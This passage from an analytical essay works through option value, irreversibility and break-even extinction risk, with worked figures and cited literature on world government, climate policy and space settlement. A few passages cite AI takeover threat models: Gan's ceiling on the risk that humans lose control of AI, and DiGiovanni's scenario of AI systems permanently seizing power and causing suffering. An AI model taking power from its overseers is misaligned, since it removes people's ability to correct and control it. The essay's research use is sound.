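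If only full and permanent adoption would reveal the truth, people would learn it too late to use it, so dependent learning would be no reason to adopt. The argument for acting in order to learn therefore supports small or reversible trials much more than permanent regimes. A trial may also mislead, because a government that behaves well while it has neighbours may behave differently when it has none. No trial in a few countries can show how a government would treat people who had nowhere else to go.

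### When both choices are irreversible

In all of these models, a planner who waits keeps every option. Economists who study climate change can't assume this, because neither cutting emissions nor delaying the cuts is fully reversible.

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a country that delays cutting emissions can't undo the damage. That is a reason to cut early. But cutting emissions requires power stations and equipment whose cost can't be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. Kolstad (1996) examined this tension in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. Pommeret and Prieur, in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, describe irreversible damage as a reason for a stronger or earlier policy and unrecoverable investment as a reason for a weaker or later one.

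Suppose that equipment to stop a country's emissions costs 30. Climate damage will prove either severe or negligible, with equal chance, and people will know which in ten years. If it is severe, the emissions of the next ten years will do 20 of damage and later emissions will do 100. Building the equipment now costs 30 in either case. If the country waits, it has a 50% chance of losing nothing and a 50% chance of suffering 20 of damage and then paying 30 to build, so the expected cost is 25 and it should wait. But if the first ten years' emissions would do 40 of damage, the expected cost of waiting rises to 35, and the country should build now. Waiting provides the same information in both examples, but in the second the irreversible damage during the delay exceeds the investment that the delay might save.

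The choice of which irreversibility to include in a model can determine whether the model favours caution. Gollier and colleagues model pollution that people can't remove, and find that this irreversibility always favours caution. They note that Kolstad instead required a country that has begun to control its emissions to control at least as much in the next period, and that precautionary policies are no longer the best in his model. Pindyck, in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, includes both irreversibilities and adds a separate reason for early action, which is that it insures against a catastrophic outcome. Such insurance can be worthwhile even if nobody expects to learn anything.

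This is the closest parallel to the choice about world government. Accepting the permanent government is like sinking money into equipment that may prove useless, and refusing it is like continuing to emit, since it leaves people exposed to a loss they can't reverse. In the land problem, the planner who preserves the forest knows somebody will be there to decide its future. The figure of 75 in the regime example rests on the same assumption, so any chance of extinction during the delay lowers that figure.

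The parallel is inexact because people can usually still learn and adjust after a mistake in either direction on climate policy. Carbon dioxide eventually leaves the atmosphere, and a country that has wasted money on equipment can spend the rest of its budget more wisely. Nobody can adjust after extinction, and people under a permanent regime may learn that it is bad without being able to do anything about it. Climate policy also allows many intermediate choices, since a country can build some of the equipment now and the rest later. If people can only accept or refuse a permanent government, they have no middle course.

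## How much extra catastrophe risk is the option to change course worth?

If waiting carries a risk of extinction, the regime example can show how large that risk would have to be to outweigh the value of being able to change course. The figures are invented to illustrate the method.

As before, the permanent regime is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20, and having no regime is worth 50. Committing now is worth 60 on average, and waiting to learn which kind of regime it is is worth 75. Let A be the value of committing now and W the value of waiting, provided humanity survives the wait. Suppose that committing is safe, that waiting adds an extinction risk d, and that extinction is worth 0. Waiting then has an expected value of (1 − d) × W, which equals A when

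d = 1 − A/W

The break-even risk, at which waiting and committing are worth the same, is 1 − 60/75 = 20%. If the extra risk is 10%, waiting is worth 67.5, which is more than the 60 from committing. If it is 30%, waiting is worth 52.5, which is less.

The break-even risk of extinction is 20%, which sounds absurdly high for a chance to think again. It is that high because committing gives up a fifth of what people could expect if they waited safely, and someone who maximises expected value regards that loss as exactly as bad as a one-fifth chance of losing everything. By the same reasoning, the break-even risk in the original world government case was 5%.

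If committing is also dangerous, the formula applies to the chance of survival if people wait divided by the chance if they commit. Suppose they have a 90% chance of surviving if they commit. Waiting is worthwhile as long as their chance of surviving is at least 80% of that, or 72%, so they should accept up to 18 percentage points of extra risk.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies the same algebra to a case where the irreversible step is the dangerous one. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that launching superintelligent AI would either kill them all immediately or lead to medicine that raises their life expectancy to 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases average life expectancy if the risk of death is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This figure depends on counting only people who already exist, and Bostrom leaves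 the interests of future generations to later work.

### When the option is worth little or less than nothing

The figure of 75 holds only if people who discover that the regime is bad refuse it. They might adopt it anyway, because they don't care or because somebody forces them to. Let r be the chance that they refuse it. A good regime still gives them 100, while a bad one gives them 50 with probability r and 20 otherwise. The value of waiting is then W = 60 + 15r.

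| Chance of refusing a bad regime (r) | Value of waiting (W) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75 | 20% |
| 50% | 67.5 | 11.1% |
| 20% | 63 | 4.8% |
| 0% | 60 | 0% |

People learn as much in the last row as in the first, but there the chance to learn isn't worth any extra risk. The value of r depends on the motives and power of the people who will decide. The forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* suggests that r may be lowest in the cases that matter most, because things have already gone wrong in a civilisation heading for an appalling future.

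The break-even risk can even be negative. This seems to conflict with Traeger's point that the option to postpone a project can't lower expected welfare, because its holder is free to ignore it. But he distinguishes this option from postponement itself, which can leave people worse off. Unlike a building plot, whose owner can decide to build at any time, a civilisation has no single owner. While some people study the regime, others may do something irreversible.

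Suppose there is a 30% chance that, during the wait, a faction seizes power permanently and creates a society worth 10, which is worse than either the bad regime or no regime. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 10 = 55.5, even with no risk of extinction. Since committing is worth 60, the break-even risk is about −8%. Waiting is better only if it makes the chance of survival at least 8% higher than committing would. In this example, waiting stops being worth any extra extinction risk once the chance of a takeover exceeds 23%.

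### When the risk recurs

The break-even risk covers the whole wait, but danger usually recurs every year. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes the risk in each period from the cumulative risk. If the risk in each period is p, the cumulative risk over N periods is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A cumulative risk of 20% over 20 periods therefore allows only about 1.1% per period.

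At 1.1% per period, the chance of extinction reaches 67% after 100 periods and 89% after 200. People who keep an option open forever under any constant risk are virtually certain to go extinct eventually. Thorstad shows that to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep its extinction risk below about two in a million per century.

People could hold an option indefinitely if the danger fell fast enough. If the risk started at 1.1% and halved each period, the total would never exceed about 2.2%. Uncertainty about the level of risk also makes long waits look better. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2.2% per period, it averages 1.1%, but the chance of surviving 200 periods is 51%, compared with 11% if the risk is known to be 1.1%. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, describe the same effect in biology and economics, where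 averaging over uncertain hazards produces a discount rate that falls as the delay gets longer.

The comparison changes if committing would reduce the risk in every later century. The simplest model in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* gives each century the same value and the same extinction risk. The expected future is worth 99 centuries if the risk is 1% per century and 199 if it is 0.5%. A permanent regime that halved the risk from 1% would be worth accepting even if it made each century nearly 50% worse. The regime's advantage would be much smaller if humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will soon give way to lasting safety. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is poorly supported.

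When the background risk is high and nobody can reduce it, delay also loses a larger share of the future's expected value. With a 20% risk in every century, the expected future is only four centuries long. If people spend the first century without a regime, at a value of 50, the break-even extra risk for that century falls from 20% to about 14%. With a background risk of 0.1% per century, it stays almost exactly 20%.

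### When to stop waiting

Someone who has already waited should compare what she is likely to learn in the next period with the risk of extinction during it, and ignore the risks she has already survived. Let V be the value of deciding now, and V′ the value of deciding one period later with better information. If the risk of extinction during that period is p, she should wait when (1 − p) × V′ is greater than V.

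Suppose a study of the regime begins with no information, so its verdict is right 50% of the time, and its error rate then halves every period. The verdict is right 75% of the time after one period and 87.5% after two.

| Periods of study | Accuracy | Value of deciding then | Highest risk worth taking for the latest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60 | |
| 1 | 75% | 65 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 70 | 7.1% |
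| 3 | 93.8% | 72.5 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 73.8 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 74.4 | 0.8% |

If each period carries a 2% risk, people should decide after three periods. That plan is worth 68.2 once the risk is included, compared with 60 for committing at the start. A fourth period would still improve their judgement, but the added risk would outweigh the improvement.

This is an instance of what Tannira and Bettencourt consider the general rule for such decisions, which is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate (which includes the hazard) and to act when the two rates are equal. Binder (2021) reaches the same condition for superintelligent AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Waiting exposes humanity to other dangers that the AI could remove, but allows time to make the AI safer. The best time to deploy is when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe deployment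 has fallen to the background extinction rate. If the deployment risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, that happens when the deployment risk is about 1%. A government that feared for its own survival and put the background risk at 1% a year would deploy when the deployment risk was about 9%.

Binder's condition covers only the next moment, and he notes that waiting longer can sometimes be worthwhile even when the next moment's gain is too small. The same problem affects the regime study if learning starts slowly. Suppose its verdict is 60% accurate after one period and 90% accurate after two. The first period alone is worthless, because a 60% verdict wouldn't change anyone's decision. But two periods at 2% risk each are worth 68.2, so people should wait for both.

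Binder also treats every successful outcome as equally good. His model can measure the benefit of making a dangerous step safer, but it assigns no value to discovering that the step leads to the wrong kind of society. Other published models have a similar limit. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates the value of a one-year pause in science. In its version with extinction, the pause delays the dangerous period by a year. People must still survive that period, and they learn nothing from the pause about what kind of society they want.

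In Bostrom's timing model, very fast safety progress favours an early launch because a short delay is enough, and very slow progress does too because even a long delay achieves little. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. The same pattern applies to learning about regimes, since people have little reason to spend decades on a question they can answer in a month or can't answer at all.

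Bostrom also considers tests that may show how dangerous the system is. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. He adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. In the regime example, r measures this same condition.

### What extinction is worth

The formula 1 − A/W holds only if extinction is worth 0. If its value is E, the break-even risk is

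d = (W − A)/(W − E)

Valuing extinction at −40 makes the break-even risk 15/115, or about 13%. Someone might choose a negative value because everyone's death would be terrible in itself, apart from the future it prevented. Someone who thinks another intelligent species would probably evolve on Earth might instead choose +40, and that value would raise the break-even risk to 43%. Adding the same number to every outcome, including extinction, changes nothing, because the break-even risk depends on how far extinction is below the other outcomes.

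Some regimes may be worse than extinction. If extinction were worth 0 and the bad regime −100 instead of 20, committing would have an expected value of 0. People should then wait at any risk short of certain extinction, provided they would reliably refuse the regime if they found it was bad.

Risk aversion can lower or raise the extinction risk worth accepting to keep options open, because committing is also a gamble on whether the regime is good. One way to represent risk aversion is to average the square roots of the values. This turns 100, 50 and 20 into about 10, 7.1 and 4.5, and lowers the break-even risk from 20% to 15%. But if the bad regime is worth only 1, which is almost as bad as extinction, risk aversion raises the break-even risk from 33% to 36%. A cautious person may therefore accept more extinction risk than a risk-neutral one to avoid a permanent disaster that leaves everyone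 alive.

If value has a low ceiling, surviving societies differ less in value. Suppose the good regime, no regime and the bad regime are worth 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86. The break-even risk is then about 6.5%, because people have much less to gain by choosing well but would still lose nearly everything through extinction.

The economist Charles Jones finds a similar sensitivity in a model of AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. He assumes a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use, according to a Stanford GSB summary. If utility is logarithmic, so that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, a planner would use the AI for 40 years, until consumption had grown 55-fold, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction (Markus Academy, 2023). If utility instead levels off quickly towards an upper limit, the planner is far more cautious, because great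 wealth adds little to a life that is already comfortable.

Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) weakens the case for accepting such high risks by letting the planner pause to work on safety and allowing growth from other sources. This is a good reason to be careful about the figure for committing in any such calculation. In the regime example, waiting is compared with adopting the regime today. If people found a safer way to get most of the regime's benefits, the 20% would no longer apply to their choice.

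The planner modelled in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even an almost negligible long-run chance of extinction, especially if she cares a lot about the future and expects AI to bring fast growth. Neither this result nor Jones's includes a choice about values or institutions, so neither estimates the value of being able to change course. They do show that reasonable assumptions about wellbeing can produce extremely different attitudes to the same extinction risk.

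### Whose losses count

Impersonal views count everyone who might live in the future, while person-affecting views, in the version Bostrom uses, count only people who already exist. On impersonal views, the delay itself does very little harm. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that humanity loses about one part in five billion of its potential each year as galaxies recede beyond reach. A thousand-year wait would therefore reduce that potential by 0.00002%, so any appreciable extinction risk during the wait would matter far more.

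People alive today would not live to see the end of a thousand-year wait. Suppose they have 40 years left, each year is worth 100 under a good regime, 50 under no regime and 20 under a bad one, and any extinction would happen at the start of the wait. Committing now gives them 40 years at an average of 60, or 2,400 in total. Waiting ten years gives them ten years at 50 and 30 at an average of 75, or 2,750, so the break-even extinction risk is 13%. For a 20-year wait, it is 4%. A 30-year wait is worse than committing now even with no extinction risk, because it leaves them only ten years in which to benefit.

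Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or miserable have more reason to want superintelligence early than people who are young and comfortable. The first group would also have more reason to want a regime that promised large and immediate improvements. Bostrom doesn't claim that this perspective settles the matter. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* suggests treating it as one caucus in a "moral parliament", where several ethical views share the decision.

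Combining views requires a common scale. Suppose someone gives equal credence to the theory behind the example and to a second theory on which every surviving future is equally good. On the second theory, waiting has no benefit, so no extra risk is worth taking for it. How much this counts against waiting overall depends on the scale she uses to compare the two theories. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several ways to set one.

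One method gives both theories the same difference in value between the best possible future and a future with no value. If the good regime is the best possible future on both theories, every surviving future is worth 100 on the second. Committing is then worth 80 on average and waiting is worth 87.5, so the break-even risk is 8.6%.

Another method scales the two theories so that the difference in value between the best and worst possible futures is the same on both. If the worst future is worth −900 on the first theory and nothing is worth less than 0 on the second, this method stretches the second theory's scale tenfold, and the break-even risk falls to 1.4%. But neither choice could lead to that worst future, so it is hard to believe that it should make people so much less willing to wait. This counts against the method, at least for decisions of this kind.

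### What to do about invented probabilities

Few people have tried to estimate the chance of a permanent bad regime. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2008) gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He calls this guesswork. He also warns that uniting the world against threats to humanity may be more dangerous than the threats.

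The effect of a figure like 5% depends on where it enters the calculation. If the regime in the example had a 5% chance of being bad, instead of 50%, committing would be worth 96 and waiting 97.5, and the break-even risk would fall from 20% to 1.5%. If 5% were instead the chance that totalitarians take over during the wait and leave a future worth nothing, the break-even risk would fall only to about 16%. Caplan's warning is a reason to count some of the danger against committing and some against waiting.

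Rough figures can still settle some decisions. Suppose someone is sure of the other values in the example but has no idea what r is. If the extra risk is 1%, waiting is better unless r is below about 4%, so she doesn't need to know whether r is 30% or 80%. If the extra risk is 10%, waiting is better only if r is above 44%, which is much harder to be confident about. The calculation is more useful for finding these thresholds than for putting a single value on the option.

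### Reversibility as a factor, a tie-breaker or a constraint

The break-even formula counts reversibility as part of expected value, as the OECD does in its cost-benefit manual. The figure of 75 already includes the benefit of being able to choose later, so the formula adds nothing further for reversibility.

Reversibility has much less influence if it is only a tie-breaker. If people put survival first and use reversibility only to choose between equally safe options, they should commit even when waiting adds a risk of only 0.1%, although waiting is then worth 74.9. A tie-breaker is more reasonable when expected values are too close to rank. Suppose experts put the extra risk between 15% and 25%, so nobody can tell whether it is above the break-even point. Waiting leaves at least a 75% chance that people will be there to correct a mistake, whereas committing leaves no chance to correct one.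 This is only a modest reason to wait, because extinction is irreversible too.

A constraint with a threshold forbids the irreversible step unless refusing it is dangerous enough. The next table compares this rule, using an arbitrary threshold of 30%, with the other two rules in the regime example.

| Extra extinction risk from waiting | Maximise expected value | Survival first, reversibility as tie-breaker | Don't commit unless the risk exceeds 30% |
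|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 10% | Wait | Commit | Wait |
| 25% | Commit | Commit | Wait |
| 35% | Commit | Commit | Commit |

At 25%, people who follow the constraint give up 3.75 points of expected value. They might accept this loss because they don't trust whoever does the calculation. A leader who wants permanent power only has to persuade the public that waiting carries a 21% risk, and a higher threshold makes that harder. A constraint that applied at any level of risk would be much harder to defend, since it would require people to wait even if they were almost certain to die.

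Limits of this kind have some formal support when regulators can't rely on either the decision-maker's motives or anyone's model of how people will learn. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a firm that learns about a technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass, and that may not care enough about harm to others. They show that a cap on the rate of expansion, adjusted as the technology grows, gives the best worst-case guarantee. The result concerns speed, so it doesn't directly justify a ban on permanent steps, but it does show why a fixed limit can be sensible for someone who lacks the trustworthy figures she would need to do better by calculation.

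In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies what happens when regulators promise to limit both danger and delay. They promise to keep the monthly chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI below a ceiling, which is close to the 1% suggested by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They also promise that each stage of development will arrive at most 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake the leading developer.

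Without further safety research, the most advanced AI in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Meeting the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety, and the whole process can last at most 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the time limit. Doing safety research first and then developing the AI at the usual pace can meet both if productivity is somewhat higher than that. Even at the lowest productivity that allows this, the policy reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

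People who adopt strict limits on both extinction risk and irreversible commitments could face the same conflict. If refusing a permanent regime breaks the first limit and accepting it breaks the second, they have no permitted choice. A threshold avoids this by specifying in advance when the ban on permanent commitments stops applying. It also has to apply to the total risk, since a ceiling of 1% a month would allow a 26% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. That is below the 30% threshold in the table, but it is more risk than the option to wait is worth.

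## Would future people use the option well?

In the regime example, waiting is worth some risk of extinction only if people would refuse a regime they had found to be bad. A similar condition applies to the larger question of whether it is good for humanity to survive at all. Not everyone finds the answer obvious. If people settle space, there may eventually be vastly more happy lives than Earth could hold, but also vastly more suffering.

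According to the option value argument for preventing extinction, people who are unsure whether the future will be good should keep humanity going and leave the decision to their successors, who will know more. Those successors can stop if they conclude that the future will be bad, but extinction cannot be reversed. Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, quotes MacAskill's 2014 version, in which humanity, if it survives, can always choose to die out later or, more realistically, to become much smaller. *The expected value of the long term future* applies the same idea to the philosopher David Benatar's question of whether existence is good or bad in general. If existence turned out to be a harm, "sufficiently unbiased descendants" could probably end it. Critics doubt that the people who most needed to stop would be unbiased enough to do so.

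### Who would be willing to stop?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, examine one form of the argument, in which later generations can decide not to settle space. They think those generations would need good values, a good idea of what settlement would be like, and the will to act on their moral conclusions even if they could make a lot of money by ignoring them. They would also have to stop everybody else from settling. If a hundred groups could each send out settlers, and each independently had a 99% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would hold back would be about 37%.

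Understanding the danger slightly better isn't enough, because people who do so but settle space anyway haven't used the option. People good enough to stop for moral reasons would probably settle space fairly humanely if they went ahead. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make a worse decision than people could make today. They still think reducing extinction risk is good in expectation on most consequentialist views, but mainly for reasons other than the option to stop.

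Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, raises the same objection on behalf of people whose moral views focus on making bad outcomes less likely. Some effective altruists had argued that such people should make preventing extinction a top priority even if they gave more optimistic views only 1% to 20% credence, since wise successors could always decide against settling space. Gloor replies that under this plan, people would follow a downside-focused morality "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when careful and altruistic thinkers already control the future. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events unexpectedly pass a point of no return and compassionate people lose control.

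DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes two ways this could happen. (An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale.) Settlers might leave Earth before humanity had reflected enough, and the distances between their civilisations would make it hard to coordinate. Or AI systems might permanently take power from humans and cause the suffering themselves. Humanity could survive either event and still be unable to stop what followed.

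Rozendal reaches the same conclusion by asking whether future people will be able and willing to change course. The option is valuable only if they are both. But in that case humanity would be wise, powerful and well coordinated, so its future would probably be good already. He allows for a few exceptions, such as a wise civilisation that finds good reason to think its own extinction would be for the best.

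*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects these objections. Its author concludes only that some effort should go into improving the futures in which humanity survives, not that anyone should make extinction more likely.

### How likely is correction when it matters?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the objection with invented figures. They assume a 50% chance that good actors will control the future, meaning people with exactly the values one would reach after ideal reflection, and a 50% chance that indifferent actors will. They also assume a 50% chance that ideal reflection would lead to a disvalue-focused view, on which preventing harm matters most, and a 50% chance that it would lead to a balanced view, which also values creating good things. If these chances are independent, each of the four combinations has a 25% chance. They assign a value of 0 to never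 settling space.

| Who controls the future | Correct moral view | Value without the option to stop | Value with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good actors | Balanced | 100 | 100 |
| Good actors | Disvalue-focused | −10 | 0 |
| Indifferent actors | Balanced | −5 | −5 |
| Indifferent actors | Disvalue-focused | −100 | −100 |
| Average | | −3.75 | −1.25 |

Settling space is a mistake in three of the four cases. Good actors control half of all these futures but only one of those three cases, so the chance that anybody corrects the mistake is a third. That figure overstates the option's benefit, because the mistake they correct is fairly mild. The option removes only 10 of the 115 units of harm from the three mistakes, or less than 9%. If indifferent actors also stopped whenever they should, the average would be 25 instead of −1.25.

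In general, the option to stop is worth

Σ p(s) × c(s) × h(s)

where the sum covers only the states in which going on would be a mistake. Here p(s) is the probability of state s, c(s) is the chance that people in that state would stop, and h(s) is the harm they would avoid by stopping. Wisdom in any other state adds nothing to the sum, because people there have no reason to stop.

In the break-even calculation, r is likewise the chance that people refuse a regime given that it is bad. Someone who is 90% sure that future people will be wise may still have to set r close to zero, if nearly all the bad regimes arise in the 10% of futures where they are not. The option to leave the world government has the same weakness, because a government with bad values is the most likely to stop people from leaving.

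The table also shows that the option would rarely determine whether survival is worthwhile. Without the option, settling space would be better than nothing if good actors controlled more than about 54% of futures. With it, they would need to control more than about 51%, so the option changes the answer only if their share is between about 51% and 54%. If good actors controlled 95% of futures, the option would remove 64% of the expected harm, but the future would already be worth about 40 without it.

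This range is so narrow because the −10 in the table reflects an assumption that good people do little harm even when they act on the wrong moral view. If they did 100 units of harm instead, settling space would never be worthwhile without the option, however many futures good people controlled, but with the option it would be worthwhile whenever they controlled more than 51%. The objection is therefore much weaker if good people's moral mistakes can be as damaging as indifference or malice.

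Factory farming is some evidence that people can correct serious harms. DiGiovanni estimates that people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat by 2020. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that people developed factory farming because they wanted meat, not because they wanted to hurt animals. They think people will more likely than not end or greatly reduce animal farming, for moral and economic reasons, although meat consumption per person has been rising for more than 50 years. If people do end it, a society without exceptional wisdom will have corrected an enormous harm.

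Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled the option more generally, and valued it at 0.07 when the 90% confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9. If the interval comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, an option that people always used correctly would be worth about 0.22. On that assumption, they expect future people to capture roughly a third of the possible benefit.

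### When the option is worth more

The option is worth more to people whose doubts about the future are mainly moral. Someone may be unsure whether the future will be good because she can't decide how heavily suffering should count against happiness. If she is optimistic about her successors, she can expect them to settle that question and act on the answer. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz think she gains nothing by leaving the decision to them if she worries that they won't be altruistic.

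Gloor also accepts that the option has some value, for three reasons. Even a civilisation that had reflected carefully might still be at some risk of causing suffering, which it could then reduce. It would also know more about the world, and might discover, for example, that failing to prevent suffering elsewhere in the universe was a greater danger than causing more of it. And if many people adopt optimistic views after reflection, the future is probably better by the standards of those views than it looks now. He concludes that option value can't make preventing extinction a top priority for someone with only a small credence in optimistic views, but is highly relevant for someone whose credence is reasonably large.

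Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate how much suffering elsewhere could matter. They guess there is a 20% chance that the universe is already full of beings or things that people would care about on reflection, and that, if so, future people would spend 25% of their altruistic resources on reducing harm there. They also guess that future people will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on directly opposed ones. On a view that counts only harm, survival would then remove about twice as much harm as it created.

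They call this an upper bound, because there may not be enough harm in the universe to use all those resources on. The result also depends heavily on the guess of 40 to 1. At 20 to 1, survival would remove as much harm as it created, and at 10 to 1 it would create about twice as much as it removed.

### What if the danger is lock-in?

A commenter on the forum post wanted its title to mention extinction, because people might otherwise think that trying to keep options open doesn't work in general. The objection may even be a reason to worry more about lock-in, because preventing lock-in can raise c(s), the chance of correction, in the futures that are going badly, while preventing extinction adds futures in which people may or may not be able to correct their mistakes.

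In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's example, if people could preserve a 10% chance of removing indifferent actors or making them stop, this would eliminate on average 10.5 of the 115 units of harm. That is slightly more than good actors eliminate by stopping every time they should. A small chance of correcting the worst futures can therefore be worth as much as ensuring that good actors always stop when they should.

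Another comment suggested that reducing the risk of undesirable lock-in is good however bad the future is likely to be, unlike reducing extinction risk. The post's author replied that even a lock-in that isn't good might prevent something worse. Suppose a permanent regime is worth 20. Without it, there is a 70% chance of a society worth 50 and a 30% chance that a cruel faction takes over, which is worth −100. Refusing the regime then has an expected value of only 5, so people should accept it although it is mediocre and permanent. Refusing would be better only if they had more than a one-in-three chance of overthrowing the faction and restoring the better society.

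### Moral learning and drift

Future people may disagree with people today about what is right because they have learnt something, or simply because their values have drifted. By today's standards, only the first is a reason to trust their decisions more.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge future values against the values that people today would hold after ideal reflection. They are fairly hopeful about successors who care about moral reflection, because they should be more intelligent and have more time, better philosophy and better evidence. New technology might also give them an idea of what other beings experience. But the result of reflection may depend on where people start, in which case values could drift at random. Drift might be especially fast among digital minds, which wouldn't share the brain structure common to all human cultures.

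Brauner and Grosse-Holz think people whose values develop differently are much more likely to be indifferent to what matters than opposed to it, since there are so many other things to care about. This is only partly reassuring, because people can do enormous harm as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Suppose people have to choose between societies A and B. One is worth 100 and the other 0, and today's evidence gives A a 60% chance of being better. Choosing A now is therefore worth 60. If successors will have learnt enough to be right 90% of the time, leaving the choice to them is worth 90. If their values will have drifted so that they choose at random, leaving it to them is worth 50. People should leave the choice to their successors if the chance that they will have learnt, rather than drifted, is above 25%.

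The society the successors would choose is weak evidence of whether they have learnt or drifted, because those who had learnt would choose B 42% of the time and those whose values had drifted would choose it 50% of the time. Their reasons for changing their minds are more useful evidence. If they found evidence and arguments that people today would also accept, they have probably learnt something. If they grew up with propaganda, or if ruthless groups outcompeted the others, drift is more likely.

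*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) provides some formal support for moral learning. It extends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a standard theory of rational choice, so that people can refine their values as well as their factual beliefs, and proves a value-of-information theorem for these refinements. In the familiar version of such a theorem, a rational person can't expect to do worse by her own standards if she gets free information before deciding. The new theorem is about refining values, so it gives no reason to welcome random changes that replace them.

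Successors don't need to share all of today's values to be worth trusting. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider someone who cares only about X, while her successors care equally about X, Y and Z. If the successors are ten times as effective and spend a third of their resources on X, they will produce more than three times as much X as she could, unless pursuing Y or Z does enough damage to X.

### Whose options are they?

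A person can keep humanity's options open without controlling how people use them. One commenter on the forum post thinks the argument works best when "I specifically am the one whose options are being kept open". Even then, the commenter thinks, a person might become selfish or lose her ideals. The commenter doesn't trust humanity as a whole to make the same choices. Humans might reflect carefully and still accept a risk of astronomical suffering for enormous benefits, or impose harsh punishments on outsiders and dissenters.

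The comments also include an example about paperclip maximisers, imaginary agents that want to fill the universe with paperclips. They might first reflect at length on whether the paperclips should be green or blue, or whether to make staples instead. This would not reassure anyone else, because the agents never question whether filling the universe with office supplies is a good idea.

A small group could also misuse humanity's options. Rozendal points out that it might end civilisation when the future looked overwhelmingly good.

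Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option not to settle space is very unlikely to have negative value. People who held back for altruistic reasons would be unlikely to do so in exactly the cases where settlement would have been good. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that giving future people a wider choice of strategies can be harmful if those people have bad values or worse judgement.

Someone who distrusts humanity this much might prefer to lock in her own values, but everyone else could make the same case for locking in theirs. Gloor describes a rule that people with different values might be able to share. They would work on things that benefit all the common moral views, instead of each working out a final view alone, and would weight each view by how likely people would be to adopt it after long reflection.

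Gloor considers the option value argument weak, but he thinks there is an intriguing case for this rule as a form of cooperation. It requires people to understand what the different views imply in practice and to have a roughly accurate idea of where reflection would lead. But they don't have to assume that future people will agree with them. They can accept the rule because it gives their views some weight, whereas they might get nothing if everyone raced to lock in their own views.

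## What would an intermediate state that keeps options open look like?

People who agree not to race to lock in their own values still need some arrangement to live under while they work out what to do. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) calls a good arrangement of this kind a viatopia. He relates it to the older ideas of piecemeal engineering, Robert Nozick's framework for utopias, and the long reflection.

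### Three older proposals

In the 1940s, the philosopher Karl Popper opposed attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. He preferred "piecemeal engineering", in which reformers pick the most urgent problems, try limited remedies and change them if they fail. This leaves society's destination open and keeps fixed only what people need to notice and correct mistakes, such as the freedom to criticise the government and vote it out. But small steps can still lead to an irreversible outcome, as with the world government that uses ten years in office to secure another twenty.

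Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined many communities that each pursue their own idea of a good life. Anyone may leave a community, and no community may impose its vision on another. How people live stays open, but these two rules have to be permanent, and somebody has to enforce them. MacAskill has proposed a similar "morally exploratory world", in which individual free choice leads to the best societies winning out over time. This helps only those who can choose, which excludes farm animals, who can't leave a society that treats them badly, and future generations, who have no say in where their ancestors settle.

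In the long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill have both promoted, humanity first reduces existential risk to a very low level, then spends a long time working out what is of value, and only then acts on the answer, as the EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* describes it. Ord suggested that this might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford proposed tens of thousands of years and gave the decision whether to spread to the stars as an example of what should wait, in a passage that MichaelA (2020) reproduces in *Quotes about the long reflection*. Humanity's final aim stays open, but nobody may take such steps in the meantime, so the long reflection forbids some things that Popper and Nozick would allow.

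### Viatopia

MacAskill defines a viatopia as a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", whatever that future turns out to be. The long reflection is one proposal for such a state, and Nozick's framework could be another. The essay, which also appears as Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), compares a viatopia to a good education, which is useful to a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do with her life. It makes the same point with travellers lost in the wilderness, who should head for high ground even if they don't know where they will go next.

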